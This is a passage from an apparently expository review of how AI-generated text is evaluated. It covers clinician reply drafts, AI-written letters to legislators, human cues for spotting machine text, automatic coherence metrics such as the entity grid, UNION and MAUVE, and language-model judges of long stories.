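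Staff often feel that drafts help even when they save no measurable time. In the pilot with 20% use, reading and writing times did not change, but staff reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. In another trial, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, saved no time on replying and sent longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafting, also found that time savings were inconsistent but staff commonly felt relief. That relief is valuable, but evaluators who want to know whether drafts save time have to measure time directly. In the Boston simulation, the oncologists said the draft made them more efficient in 77% of cases, but the study did not measure how long they took.

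Clinicians rate drafts from newer models higher. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six blinded clinicians rated the quality of replies to 51 messages. Drafts from Epic, a medical records software company, averaged 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from the hospital's own systems averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the clinicians expected these to need less editing. The study did not measure editing time, and it used only single-message exchanges, so it couldn't test whether a draft would contradict an earlier one.

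### Counting the edits

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the editing by comparing each draft with a reply that a clinician wrote to the same message. A trained model matches the sentences in the two. Let M be the number of matches, A the number of sentences the clinician would have to add, and D the number they would have to delete. The score, called edit-F1, combines the share of the draft worth keeping, M/(M + D), with the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, M/(M + A):

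F1 = 2M/(2M + A + D)

Suppose a doctor would write four sentences, and the draft has twelve, two of which match the doctor's. There are two matches (M = 2), two sentences to add (A = 2) and ten to delete (D = 10), so the score is 4/16, or 0.25. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret such a score as a 25% reduction in editing, if adding a sentence takes as much work as deleting one. Here, editing the draft takes twelve steps, 25% fewer than the sixteen needed to delete all twelve sentences and write four new ones. But a doctor who ignored the draft would only have to write four sentences. A draft with a positive score can therefore still take the doctor more time, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that editing may take doctors longer than writing the reply themselves.

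The best commercial model the researchers tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what clinicians' replies usually contain, scored 0.26. A clinician's own reply scored 0.24 when the researchers treated it as a draft and compared it with another clinician's reply. Competent clinicians write such different replies that a low score against one of them doesn't show that a draft is bad, and any other reference text has the same weakness.

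The systematic differences between clinicians' and models' replies are more useful. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special adaptation did so in 2%. These models offered a treatment plan in 82% of replies, compared with 19% for clinicians. If a patient hasn't said where the pain is, asking is the better reply, though one with a treatment plan may look more complete to an outside rater.

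### Letters to state legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University evaluated letters by whether the recipients answered them. In 2020 they had students write to US state legislators for and against causes such as gun control. They gave GPT-3, then a leading model, twelve of these letters as examples, covering a left-wing and a right-wing position on each of six issues. GPT-3 then generated 100 letters for each position. A program sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to more than 7,000 legislators, about five each.

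*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 17.3% of the letters written by students and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3. The difference of 1.9 percentage points is statistically significant and means that GPT-3's letters received 11% fewer replies. Kreps and Kriner's own account, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (Brookings), reports almost identical reply rates on gun control and health. GPT-3's letters received fewer replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by about four points at most.

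A response rate measures how often recipients answer a letter when they have other work to do, whereas raters in a study read whatever the researchers give them. The legislators' offices didn't know about the experiment, and answering took time. Because the senders varied the kind of letter at random, any systematic difference in replies must come from the letters.

A reply doesn't show that the recipient believed the letter. One letter written by GPT-3 came from a Rebecca Johnson who called herself a single father. According to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023), the legislator wrote back to support the letter's view on gun rights and ask for a meeting, but also asked whether the sender's name was really Rebecca. The response rate counts this reply the same as one from a legislator who noticed nothing odd. The experimenters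 had taken the senders' names from lists of common names, so GPT-3 may not have caused the mismatch between "Rebecca" and "father".

The rates also can't show how many machine-written letters the offices recognized, despite Gothamist's headline. If offices never answered the ones they recognized and treated the rest like the students' letters, they recognized 11%. If they answered recognized letters half as often as the others, they recognized 22%. More than 80% of the students' letters also got no answer, and nobody knows whether the offices found those letters unconvincing, had no time, or never opened them.

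When Kreps and Kriner contacted legislators afterwards, some said they had spotted fakes by their lack of local detail. A few represented districts so small that an unfamiliar name was enough to identify a fake. An outside rater couldn't have made these checks because they depend on facts the recipient knows.

### Mistaken cues

*Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) studied which cues in a text readers rely on when they know nothing about the sender. In six experiments, 4,600 people read short self-descriptions of the kind found on Airbnb, a dating site and a freelancing site. Half came from real users and half from GPT-2 or GPT-3, both long outdated. In the main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Neither a cash bonus nor immediate feedback improved their accuracy.

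Participants nevertheless agreed with one another more than they would have by guessing randomly, so they shared some mistaken ideas. The table shows how features of a text changed the odds that readers would call it machine-written and the odds that it really was. A value above 1 means texts with more of the feature had higher odds.

| Feature of the text | Odds that readers said "machine" | Odds that it was a machine's |
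|---|---|---|
| Repetition | × 1.08 | × 1.47 |
| Nonsense | × 1.11 | × 1.23 |
| Grammatical problems | × 1.05 | × 0.85 |
| Unusual word pairs | × 1.04 | × 0.67 |
| Contractions such as "I'm" | × 0.95 | × 1.13 |
| Words about family | × 0.91 | no clear link |
| First-person pronouns | × 0.93 | no clear link |

Readers were right to suspect repetition and nonsense, and would have reached 59% accuracy by relying on those two cues alone. But they also took poor grammar as a sign of machine writing, although it was more common in human texts, and assumed that texts mentioning family were written by people.

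The researchers then used these mistakes to fool new readers. They trained a program on earlier readers' guesses, generated a large batch of profiles, and kept those the program predicted would seem human. Readers took 65.7% of these for human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by real people. The underlying models had not improved, so the program was only cherry-picking profiles that seemed human. An evaluator who rewards letters for sounding personal may do the same, and could favour a letter to Mr Osei that mentions the writer's own children shivering without a boiler but doesn't answer his question about the £40.

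### What the letter says about its sender

Recipients also use a letter to judge the person who sent it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you note from a friend, feedback from a colleague, or an application for a job as a nanny or data analyst. ChatGPT had written all four messages. The researchers told one group that Alex had written the message alone, another that a chatbot had written all of it, and a third that either was possible. They told a fourth group nothing about the source.

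Participants rated Alex on ten qualities, such as sincerity and intelligence, which the researchers combined into one score with an average of about zero. Alex scored 0.39 when described as the sole author and −0.94 when described as having sent a chatbot's text unchanged. One participant wrote, "I would find Alex to be lazy and insincere." When participants had no information about how the message was written, the score was 0.43, so they apparently assumed that Alex had written it. Yet 46% of them had used a chatbot for their own messages in the previous two weeks.

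In the group that knew either was possible, the score was 0.13. If people average the scores for the two certain cases, weighted by how likely they think each case is, they gave a chatbot a probability of (0.39 − 0.13)/(0.39 + 0.94), or about 20%. This isn't directly comparable with the 46%, because many of those users may only have used a chatbot to edit their own messages.

Blinded ratings should therefore predict fairly well what recipients will think of a sender, as long as nobody raises the question of AI. An organization that plans to disclose its use of a model should test its letters with the disclosure included. The penalty for disclosure may depend on the kind of letter. Hu and colleagues describe a survey of 1,455 people in which learning that AI had helped write a reply to a patient reduced satisfaction only slightly. Patients mainly want information from such a reply, while a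 thank-you note is valuable largely because a friend took the trouble to write it.

### Evaluating a whole correspondence

Mr Osei's housing association would learn more from a random sample of complete threads than from a larger sample of single letters. Before seeing the model's draft, an employee could use the thread and the repair records to list what the reply must do. The reply to Mr Osei must acknowledge the missed visit, give a confirmed time after two in the afternoon, explain what happened to the heaters and answer the question about the £40. A rater can then check the draft against the list and mark any promise the association cannot keep. The draft above fails on every item, which an average score for politeness and clarity would not have shown.

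If employees edit the drafts before sending them, the association should record what they change, how long each reply takes from opening the message to sending the answer, and how often they discard the draft. It should compare these times with those of employees who write replies without drafts. It could also plant errors in a few drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and stop those letters before they go out. Without planted errors, it can't tell whether employees are making fewer edits because the model is improving or because they have stopped checking.

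After the letters go out, the association can count how many tenants write again about the same problem within two weeks, and how many are at home when the engineer calls. To compare drafted replies with ordinary ones, it should randomly assign each tenancy to receive only one kind, because a tenant's second letter depends on the answer to the first. If 20% of tenants write again after an ordinary reply and 25% after a drafted one, the association needs about 1,100 tenants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also phone some of the tenants who didn't write again to find out whether the problem was fixed or they gave up.

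## Automatic metrics of coherence

An automatic metric needs no human reader, so it can score every output in full, and scoring a thousand outputs takes little more effort than scoring ten. It therefore avoids the excerpts and small samples that weaken human evaluation. However, it is difficult to find a computation whose result depends on coherence.

### Word overlap and perplexity

BLEU measures the share of an output's sequences of one to four words that also occur in a reference text. ROUGE mostly measures the reverse, the share of the reference text's sequences that occur in the output. Researchers designed both metrics for translation and summarization, where good answers tend to resemble one another.

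*UNION* (Guan and Huang, 2020) gives an example in which BLEU scores an incoherent story above a coherent one. The prompt puts a man called Jack in a bar, and in the human story he finds a lost phone and returns it. In one machine story, he keeps ordering beers, passes out and wakes up to find that he has lost over a hundred dollars. This story makes sense but shares few phrases with the human version, and its BLEU score is 0.14. In another, which scores 0.20, the bartender tells Jack to leave, Jack starts drinking, and he somehow returns while the police arrive on his way home. Across 400 machine-written stories of five sentences each, BLEU's correlation with people's judgments was 0.03.

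Perplexity needs no reference text. If a text has N tokens, and a language model gives the i-th token probability p_i in light of everything before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i).

If every token has a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. Low perplexity means the text is predictable, but incoherent text can also be very predictable. For example, once a sentence has appeared twice, a third appearance is easy to predict.

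Evaluators sometimes look for perplexity close to that of human writing instead of the lowest possible value. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) built a generator to exploit this. It picked the first 15% of each text's tokens entirely at random, then chose the rest to bring the perplexity as near as possible to the human level. The resulting texts were nonsense, but their perplexity differed from that of human text by only 0.05, compared with 1.54 for GPT-2's best ordinary output.

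### The entity grid, step by step

In *Modeling Local Coherence* (2008), Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata proposed a metric of local coherence. It relies on the fact that a coherent text keeps returning to the same people and things and tends to put the important ones in prominent grammatical positions.

Their entity grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity. A cell contains S if the entity is the subject of the sentence, O if it is the object, X if it has some other role, and – if the sentence does not mention it. Here are three invented sentences:

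> Tom Hale inspected the roof. He ordered 200 tiles. The tiles arrived on Friday.

Once a program has worked out that "he" is Tom Hale, the grid looks like this:

| Sentence | Hale | roof | tiles | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hale inspected the roof | S | O | – | – |
| 2. He ordered 200 tiles | S | – | O | – |
| 3. The tiles arrived on Friday | – | – | S | X |

The program then goes down each column and records every transition, the pair of entries for two consecutive sentences. Hale's column gives SS and S–, the roof's gives O– and ––, the tiles' gives –O and OS, and Friday's gives –– and –X. With four possible entries there are sixteen possible types of transition, and the share of each type is one feature of the text. Here –– accounts for two of the eight transitions, and the other six types that occur account for one each.

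Now swap the last two sentences:

> Tom Hale inspected the roof. The tiles arrived on Friday. He ordered 200 tiles.

| Sentence | Hale | roof | tiles | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hale inspected the roof | S | O | – | – |
| 3. The tiles arrived on Friday | – | – | S | X |
| 2. He ordered 200 tiles | S | – | O | – |

The transitions are now S–, –S, O–, ––, –S, SO, –X and X–. Only one of the eight (SO) carries an entity over from one sentence to the next, compared with two (SS and OS) in the original order. –S, which did not occur before, now occurs twice, because the tiles appear as a subject without introduction and Hale returns after a gap.

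To turn the features into a score, a program learns a weight for each one from pairs of texts, one more coherent than the other. If SS and OS get positive weights and –S gets a negative one, the original order will score higher. The shares are stable only in texts with many more than three sentences.

The grid records the entities in each sentence but not the claims about them. "He did not order the tiles" has the same row as "He ordered 200 tiles". Replacing the second sentence with the first would create a contradiction, since tiles that Hale did not order would arrive on Friday, but the score would not change. Correcting the date of the rent increase in the landlord's letter to Miriam would not change the grid's pattern either.

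### Why shuffled sentences are an easy test

Shuffling sentences is an easy way to make pairs of texts for training and testing a coherence metric. Researchers put the sentences of a human-written text in random order and check whether the metric gives the original a higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. The method needs no human ratings, and a small collection of articles supplies many pairs because even ten sentences have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

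A metric that fails the shuffling test is probably useless, but passing is only weak evidence that a metric measures coherence. Shuffling damages a text almost everywhere, putting pronouns before the names they stand for and replies before questions. A program could do well by checking only whether full names come before pronouns. Language models rarely make mistakes of that kind, since they write their sentences in a sensible order. In the contradictions that Li and colleagues found in long stories, the conflicting statements were usually a quarter of the story apart.

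The letter to Miriam would also pass, because the version Edwin Marsh sent is clearly more coherent than a shuffled copy in which the bank form comes before the greeting. A metric only has to pick the better version, so it could get this pair right without detecting the builder's changed name or the broken promise.

### Similarity between neighbouring sentences

Another approach uses an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine, is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. Averaging the cosine over all pairs of adjacent sentences gives a score that falls when the text jumps between unrelated subjects.

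A text that repeats one sentence throughout gets the highest possible score, because identical sentences have a similarity of 1. A good letter that discusses the roof, then the rent, then the wall loses points at each change of subject.

Callan and Foster (2023), in *How interesting and coherent are the stories*, tested a metric that compares neighbouring sentences using the embeddings of their individual words. They used 100 stories, averaging 77 words, by GPT-Neo, an open model far weaker than today's. At least six people rated how much sense each story made on a seven-point scale. Similarity between neighbouring sentences correlated with these ratings at 0.21, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation in rated coherence. The 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.39, so the true correlation could be close to zero.

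Several of the highest-scoring stories were repetitive. In the story most similar to its prompt, alien fleets arrive a decade later, a thousand years later and a hundred years later, mostly to destroy whoever came before. Callan and Foster attribute its score partly to the recurring phrase "years later". People still ranked it fifteenth out of 100 despite the repetition.

Callan and Foster also tried BERT, an older language model that Google trained partly to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text. BERT classified 497 of 531 pairs of neighbouring sentences as consecutive, so its results barely distinguished good stories from bad ones. This is unsurprising, since GPT-Neo produces plausible continuations and BERT was checking for them.

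### Training a metric on damaged stories

UNION is a metric that learns from examples. Guan and Huang first looked at 381 faulty machine-written stories and found that annotators saw conflicting logic in 67.5% of them, unrelated material in 56.2% and repetition in 44.1%. They then automatically damaged human-written stories in similar ways by repeating phrases or sentences, replacing words or sentences, changing the order of sentences, and adding or removing "not". Half the damaged stories had one kind of damage and the rest two to four.

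Guan and Huang trained BERT to estimate the probability that a story was an undamaged original, and they used that probability as the UNION score. They also trained the model to reconstruct the original from the damaged version, which improved the results. UNION's correlation with people's judgments was 0.37 on both five-sentence stories and longer ones, while perplexity's was 0.25 and −0.07. The longer stories came from a Reddit writing forum and had been cut to about 200 words, partly because people rarely agreed about longer ones. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so UNION could not process a 10,000-word story in one piece.

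*OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is a larger set of tests, with 2,000 stories by five models and five ratings for each story. UNION was again the best metric, with a correlation with the ratings of 0.41 for short stories and 0.33 for longer ones. But these figures mix stories by good and bad models. Among GPT-2's longer stories alone, the correlation was 0.04. By the best-of-n arithmetic given earlier, using UNION to pick the best of ten such stories would gain only about 1.54 × 0.04, or 0.06 standard deviations, over picking at random.

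The second part of *OpenMEVA* tests metrics on human stories that have been damaged in one way at a time. The table gives the correlation between each metric and whether a story was intact, so higher is better. Perplexity comes from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on similar stories, and low values count as good. The shorter stories had about 50 words and the longer ones about 250.

| Damage | Perplexity, short | UNION, short | Perplexity, longer | UNION, longer |
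|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase or sentence repeated | 0.03 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.23 |
| Sentence repeated in other words | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Characters swapped | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Common sense violated (trick-or-treating at Christmas) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Statement reversed | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Unrelated words or sentences added | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
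| Cause and effect swapped | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Order of events swapped | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

UNION was trained to recognize corrupted stories, most often ones with reordered sentences, yet its scores barely changed when two events in a longer story were swapped. The training had taught it little about the order in which events can happen.

Success on artificial damage did not carry over well to real faults either. Guan and colleagues found that UNION had a correlation of 0.37 on longer human stories with reversed statements, but only 0.19, which was not statistically significant, on machine-written stories that annotators had marked down for conflicting logic. The two sets contain different proportions of sound stories, so the figures are only roughly comparable. A drop is still plausible, because an inserted "not" often clashes with the words next to it, while models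 tend to contradict themselves in natural sentences.

UNION was also very sensitive to spelling. Typos in fewer than 2% of a short story's words produced a correlation of 0.60, against 0.17 for reversed statements. The makeup of the tests explains part of that gap, but even after a correction for this, typos lower the score nearly three times as much as reversed statements do. An evaluator who used UNION on letters would mostly find spelling mistakes.

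### Comparing two collections of text

Pillutla and colleagues introduced MAUVE, a metric that measures how closely a collection of outputs resembles a collection of human texts, rather than scoring individual texts. It turns every text in both collections into an embedding, pools the embeddings and sorts them into groups of similar ones (500 groups by default). It then calculates the share of the human texts that falls into each group (P) and the share of the outputs that does (Q).

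A model can differ from people in two ways. It may often produce text that people seldom write, or it may fail to produce text that people do write. MAUVE measures both against a mixture of the two collections, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P|R) = Σ P(j) log(P(j)/R(j)).

The sum runs over the groups j, and the result is zero when P and R are identical. KL(Q|R) measures the first kind of difference and KL(P|R) measures the second. Using the mixture R avoids the infinite result that comparing P directly with Q would give whenever one collection had no texts in a group.

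Suppose texts fall into only three groups, with shares of 40%, 40% and 20% for human texts (P) and 80%, 20% and 0% for a model's outputs (Q). With λ = 0.5, the mixture (R) is 60%, 30% and 10%, KL(Q|R) is 0.149 and KL(P|R) is 0.092. MAUVE converts each divergence d into exp(−5d), which gives 0.47 and 0.63. These are the coordinates of one point on the curve traced by varying λ from 0 to 1, and the MAUVE score is the area under that curve. The score is 1 if the two sets of shares are the same and approaches 0 as they become more different.

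This works only if the shares are accurate, which requires many texts. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 outputs for each model and setting, an average of ten per group. With 100 outputs, there would be fewer texts than groups, and two collections from the same source could look quite different by chance. Using only ten groups would reduce this noise but hide most differences. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data, recommends equal sample sizes because the size of the collections affects the result.

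The calculation doesn't work for a single text. One letter puts 100% of Q into one group, so it would get the same score as any other letter in that group. The letter to Miriam and a corrected version of it would probably fall in the same group and so get the same score. A set of 5,000 copies of one excellent story would score close to zero.

MAUVE works well for its intended purpose. Always choosing the most probable token makes GPT-2 repeat itself badly, and that method scored 0.02. Ordinary random sampling scored 0.88, and sampling only from the more probable tokens scored 0.94. People also preferred this restricted sampling to ordinary sampling. Across eight combinations of model size and method, MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's choices of the more sensible text. But eight is a small sample, and people read continuations of at most 256 tokens, about 190 words.

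The embedding model can also leave much of a long text out of the score. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, inserted errors into texts and found that MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings was insensitive to errors at the beginning or in the middle. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) points out that several other popular embedding models cut off everything after the first 75 to 256 tokens. A 75-token limit would cut off the letter to Miriam at about the point where Edwin turns to the rent.

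### Good at ranking systems, poor at judging stories

In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) compared 72 automatic metrics with human ratings of the same stories. Their dataset, HANNA, has 1,056 stories. For each of 96 prompts, it includes one story by a person and one by each of ten systems dating from 2018 to 2021. Three people rated every story from 1 to 5 on relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. The human-written stories averaged 4.43 for coherence, and the best system's stories averaged 3.31.

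The researchers calculated the correlations in two ways, leaving out the human stories. For the story-level figure, they compared the ten machine stories for each prompt, then averaged the results over all 96 prompts. For the system-level figure, they averaged each system's scores over the 96 prompts, then compared the ten averages.

The best metric for coherence reached 0.88 at the system level and only 0.38 at the story level. The best story-level metric was a count of repeated three-word sequences, which did better than every metric that used a trained language model. It probably did well because the old systems repeated themselves so much. Current models repeat phrases far less, so the count should be less informative for their stories.

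Some of the weakness at the story level comes from the raters, whose average coherence rating had a reliability of only 0.29. Even a metric that measured true coherence perfectly would correlate with such noisy ratings at only about √0.29, or 0.54. The correlation of 0.38 looks better compared with that maximum, although the reliability estimate is itself uncertain (95% interval 0.10 to 0.48).

The 0.88 correlation is less impressive than it looks because the ten systems differed widely in quality. When the researchers removed the weakest systems, most of the correlations fell at first. BaryScore, the metric that reached 0.88, was also very poor at deciding which of two systems was better, which is what people choosing a model usually need to know. Chhun and colleagues strongly advised researchers to keep using human ratings. *EvolvR* (2025) has since used HANNA to train a language model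 to rate stories.

### Five measures on newer models

Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs Vision-Language Models*, applied several measures to newer systems. People and five models wrote stories about the same 60 sequences of film images, with a passage of text for each image. The researchers computed five scores for every story:

- Repeated reference divides the average number of mentions per character or thing by the number of characters and things, so it is high when a story keeps returning to a few of them.
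- Variety of links is the number of different kinds of connection between neighbouring passages, such as cause or sequence in time, divided by the number of connections.
- Topic change is the share of neighbouring passages that have different topics.
- Character persistence combines how steadily a character reappears with how much of the story the character covers.
- Picture matching compares the characters and things in the text with those in the images.

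| Measure | People | Models | Models not significantly different from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reference | 0.77 | 0.58–0.73 | Llama 4 Scout |
| Variety of links | 0.46 | 0.35–0.43 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| Topic change | 0.43 | 0.26–0.38 | Qwen3-VL |
| Character persistence | 0.39 | 0.08–0.38 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, InternVL3 |
| Picture matching | 0.45 | 0.15–0.58 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, InternVL3, Qwen3-VL |

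Every model matched people on at least one measure, and GPT-4o was significantly better at picture matching. People's stories went beyond what the images showed and used more causal links, while most models relied more on chronological order. The average of the five scores separated people from models more clearly than most individual scores did. People averaged 0.50, significantly higher than every model (0.32 to 0.46).

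Length may explain part of the gap. The human stories averaged 76 words and the models' 177, and a longer story has room for more characters and objects, which tends to lower the score for repeated reference. The researchers also gave both people and models more detailed instructions, which produced human stories averaging 165 words. In these longer stories, people's score for repeated reference fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and their score for topic change fell from 0.42 to 0.34. People still had the highest average overall, but their lead over GPT-4o shrank from 0.04 to 0.01, a change that was not statistically significant.

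A higher score may not mean more coherence. A story that took each passage from a different book would get the maximum score for topic change, while measures of similarity between neighbouring sentences would penalize the same changes. Ilinykh and colleagues did not check their combined score against readers' ratings, so it is good evidence that people and models organize stories differently, but not that readers would find the human stories more coherent.

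Lappin (2026), who worked on the study, goes further in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, suggesting that human narrative is both less predictable and more cohesive than the models', and that this may reflect deeper understanding. The evidence that human stories are less predictable is strong. When Qwen3-VL computed the probabilities, the original human stories had an average perplexity of 13.6 and the models' stories between 3.1 and 4.3, and two other models gave the same ranking. The claim that human stories are more cohesive depends on accepting the five measures, none of which tests understanding.

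### Which faults the metrics can detect

The table combines the test results above with what follows from how each metric works.

| Metric | Topic drift | Repetition | Broken reference | Factual contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE | Only as a departure from the reference text | No | No | No |
| Perplexity | Abrupt changes, weakly | No, often lowers perplexity | Sometimes | Weakly, in short texts |
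| Entity grid | When neighbouring sentences share no entities | No, looks like continuity | Sometimes | No |
| Neighbouring-sentence similarity | Abrupt changes only | No, raises the score | No | No |
| UNION | Weakly | Yes, best in short texts | Sometimes | Weakly |
| MAUVE | Only if common across outputs | Only if common across outputs | Not shown | Not shown |
| Count of repeated phrases | No | Yes, if the wording is the same | No | No |
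| Ilinykh and colleagues' measures | Counts changes, good or bad | Not directly | Partly | No |

Gradual drift is harder to detect than the table may suggest. A letter could move from the roof to the chapel, then to the vicar, then to his goats, and never answer Miriam's question. Because each subject leads naturally to the next, both the entity grid and neighbouring-sentence similarity would give the letter a high score. Comparing every passage with the prompt would reveal the drift, but it would also lower the score of a story that moves on from the prompt as it develops.

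Fast metrics are still worth running for the faults they catch. A housing association could count repeated phrases in all of its 1,000 letters in a few seconds and have an employee read the twenty most repetitive. The count would not reveal that a letter promises one rent and charges another. To detect that contradiction, a program has to work out what each sentence means and compare it with distant sentences, which is why Li and colleagues used a prompted language model as the checker in *Lost in Stories*.

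## Language models as judges of long text

A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to rate or compare texts. They are now common in research on long text, mainly because a model can read hundreds of complete stories in an afternoon, which would take a person weeks.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is direct scoring, in which the evaluator gives a model the text and asks it to rate a named quality with a number. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) asked two models to rate 1,056 stories from 1 to 5 on six qualities, one at a time, such as how surprising the ending was. A program then extracted the number from each reply. They used four wordings of the prompt and asked three times with each, because the answer can vary, which produced about 150,000 ratings.

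In a pairwise choice, the language model gets two texts labelled A and B and picks one. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) asked for a brief comparison before the verdict. The evaluator can turn the wins into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, as with human choices.

A checklist splits the verdict into small questions. For the landlord's letter to Miriam, these might include "Does the builder have the same name throughout?" and "Does the letter keep every promise it makes?" The score is the share of questions answered "yes". Jain (2025), in *Human-Aligned Long-Form Evaluation (HALF-Eval)*, used a graded version for articles and blogs. A model scores each question, and a second program combines the scores. In the simplest case, the result is a weighted sum Σ w_i c_i, where c_i is the score for question i and w_i is a weight learned from people's overall ratings. A checklist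 shows why a text lost points, but it misses faults that nobody thought to list.

The fourth method is an error search like the one in *Lost in Stories*, in which the model must quote the conflicting passages. To report the broken promise to Miriam, it would have to quote three sentences.

### Right about systems, wrong about stories

Chhun and colleagues took their stories from HANNA, a collection in which people had already rated stories by older systems. Their judges were small models from 2023 and GPT-3.5, all now far behind current models. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of item pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a correlation of 0.70 means that 85% of pairs are in the same order.

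When Chhun and colleagues compared the average scores of whole systems, the best judge, Beluga-13B, had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, compared with 0.73 for an individual human rater. On single stories, Beluga-13B's correlation was only 0.25, which means it ordered about 62% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

These invented scores show how a judge can rank systems perfectly and still be poor at judging stories:

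| System | Readers' scores for four stories | Judge's scores for the same stories | Readers' average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| C | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 4 | 4 |

The readers and the judge both rank system C first and system A last, so the correlation between systems is 1. But within each system, the judge's scores are unrelated to the readers'. The readers and the judge put 26 of the 66 pairs of stories in the same order and 16 in opposite orders. The other 24 pairs are tied for the readers, the judge or both. Kendall's correlation, adjusted for ties, is 0.19.

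HANNA has 96 stories per system, so averaging a judge's scores shrinks its random errors roughly tenfold. Averaging does not reduce an error that affects all of a system's stories, such as a bias toward that system's style. The weakest systems in HANNA also make the ranking easier, as they do for the automatic metrics. Beluga-13B gave one of them an average of 1.49 out of 5, compared with 2.63 for GPT-2.

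Repeating a rating with the same judge doesn't reveal a consistent bias. Beluga-13B's three ratings for coherence had a reliability of 0.93, compared with 0.29 for the three human raters, but a judge can make the same error every time. Detailed scoring guidelines tended to lower the judges' agreement with people on single stories.

Newer judges give mixed results on single stories. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three human raters on 200 items, compared with 0.40 for one human rater against the median of the other two. The comparison slightly favors Gemini, because a median of three is less noisy than a median of two, but Gemini was clearly in the same range as a person. Agreement was weaker in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026). On stories by people, a model judge's correlation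 with human ratings exceeded 0.30 for only one of eleven qualities, elaboration, and was 0.01 for surprise.

### Stories of 40,000 words

Most of these stories are short, but *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) tested a judge on much longer ones. The paper introduces NarraWorld, a memory system that tracks facts, characters' beliefs and unfinished plots while a model writes. GPT-5 wrote stories of 14 chapters and at least 40,000 words using one of three methods: NarraWorld, a rival memory system called StructMem, or the full earlier text in its prompt. Human readers, two per story, scored fifteen complete stories, five from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the model judge.

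| Method | Readers' average (out of 100) | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| NarraWorld | 84.50 | 90.24 |
| StructMem | 80.50 | 86.92 |
| Full earlier text | 80.06 | 85.03 |

The judge scored the stories 5.71 points higher than the readers did on average, but it ranked the three methods in the same order. A judge ranking three methods at random would match the readers one time in six. Across the fifteen stories, the correlation between the judge's scores and the readers' was 0.55. With so few stories, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.83, so the judge could be anywhere from almost useless to very good at scoring single stories. The judge's averages in the table are identical to those the paper reports for a larger set of fifteen stories per method, so the 5.71-point difference may come partly from comparing different stories.

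The judge scored each chapter separately and based its final score for the whole story on the opening material and a running summary, even though a model can read a whole novel. It could detect a contradiction between chapters 2 and 11 only if the summary kept both facts, whereas the human readers had the complete text.

Ho and colleagues checked their two judges differently, by reading what the judges had written about stories of up to 60,000 words without knowing which system had produced a story or which model had judged it. They agreed with 136 of 160 faults reported by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 132 of 160 reported by GPT-5.4 mini. They also found the reasons for 80 of 96 scores justified, but they did not try to match the scores themselves, so this check is weak evidence about whether the scores were too high.

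The number of faults the judges report is also hard to interpret. Stories from the researchers' own system received an average of 84 critical comments at 20 pages and 86 at 100 pages, though the longer stories had about four times as many words. The judges commented on the whole story, five random sections and five random sentences, whatever the length. The totals can help compare systems, but they don't count all of a story's faults.

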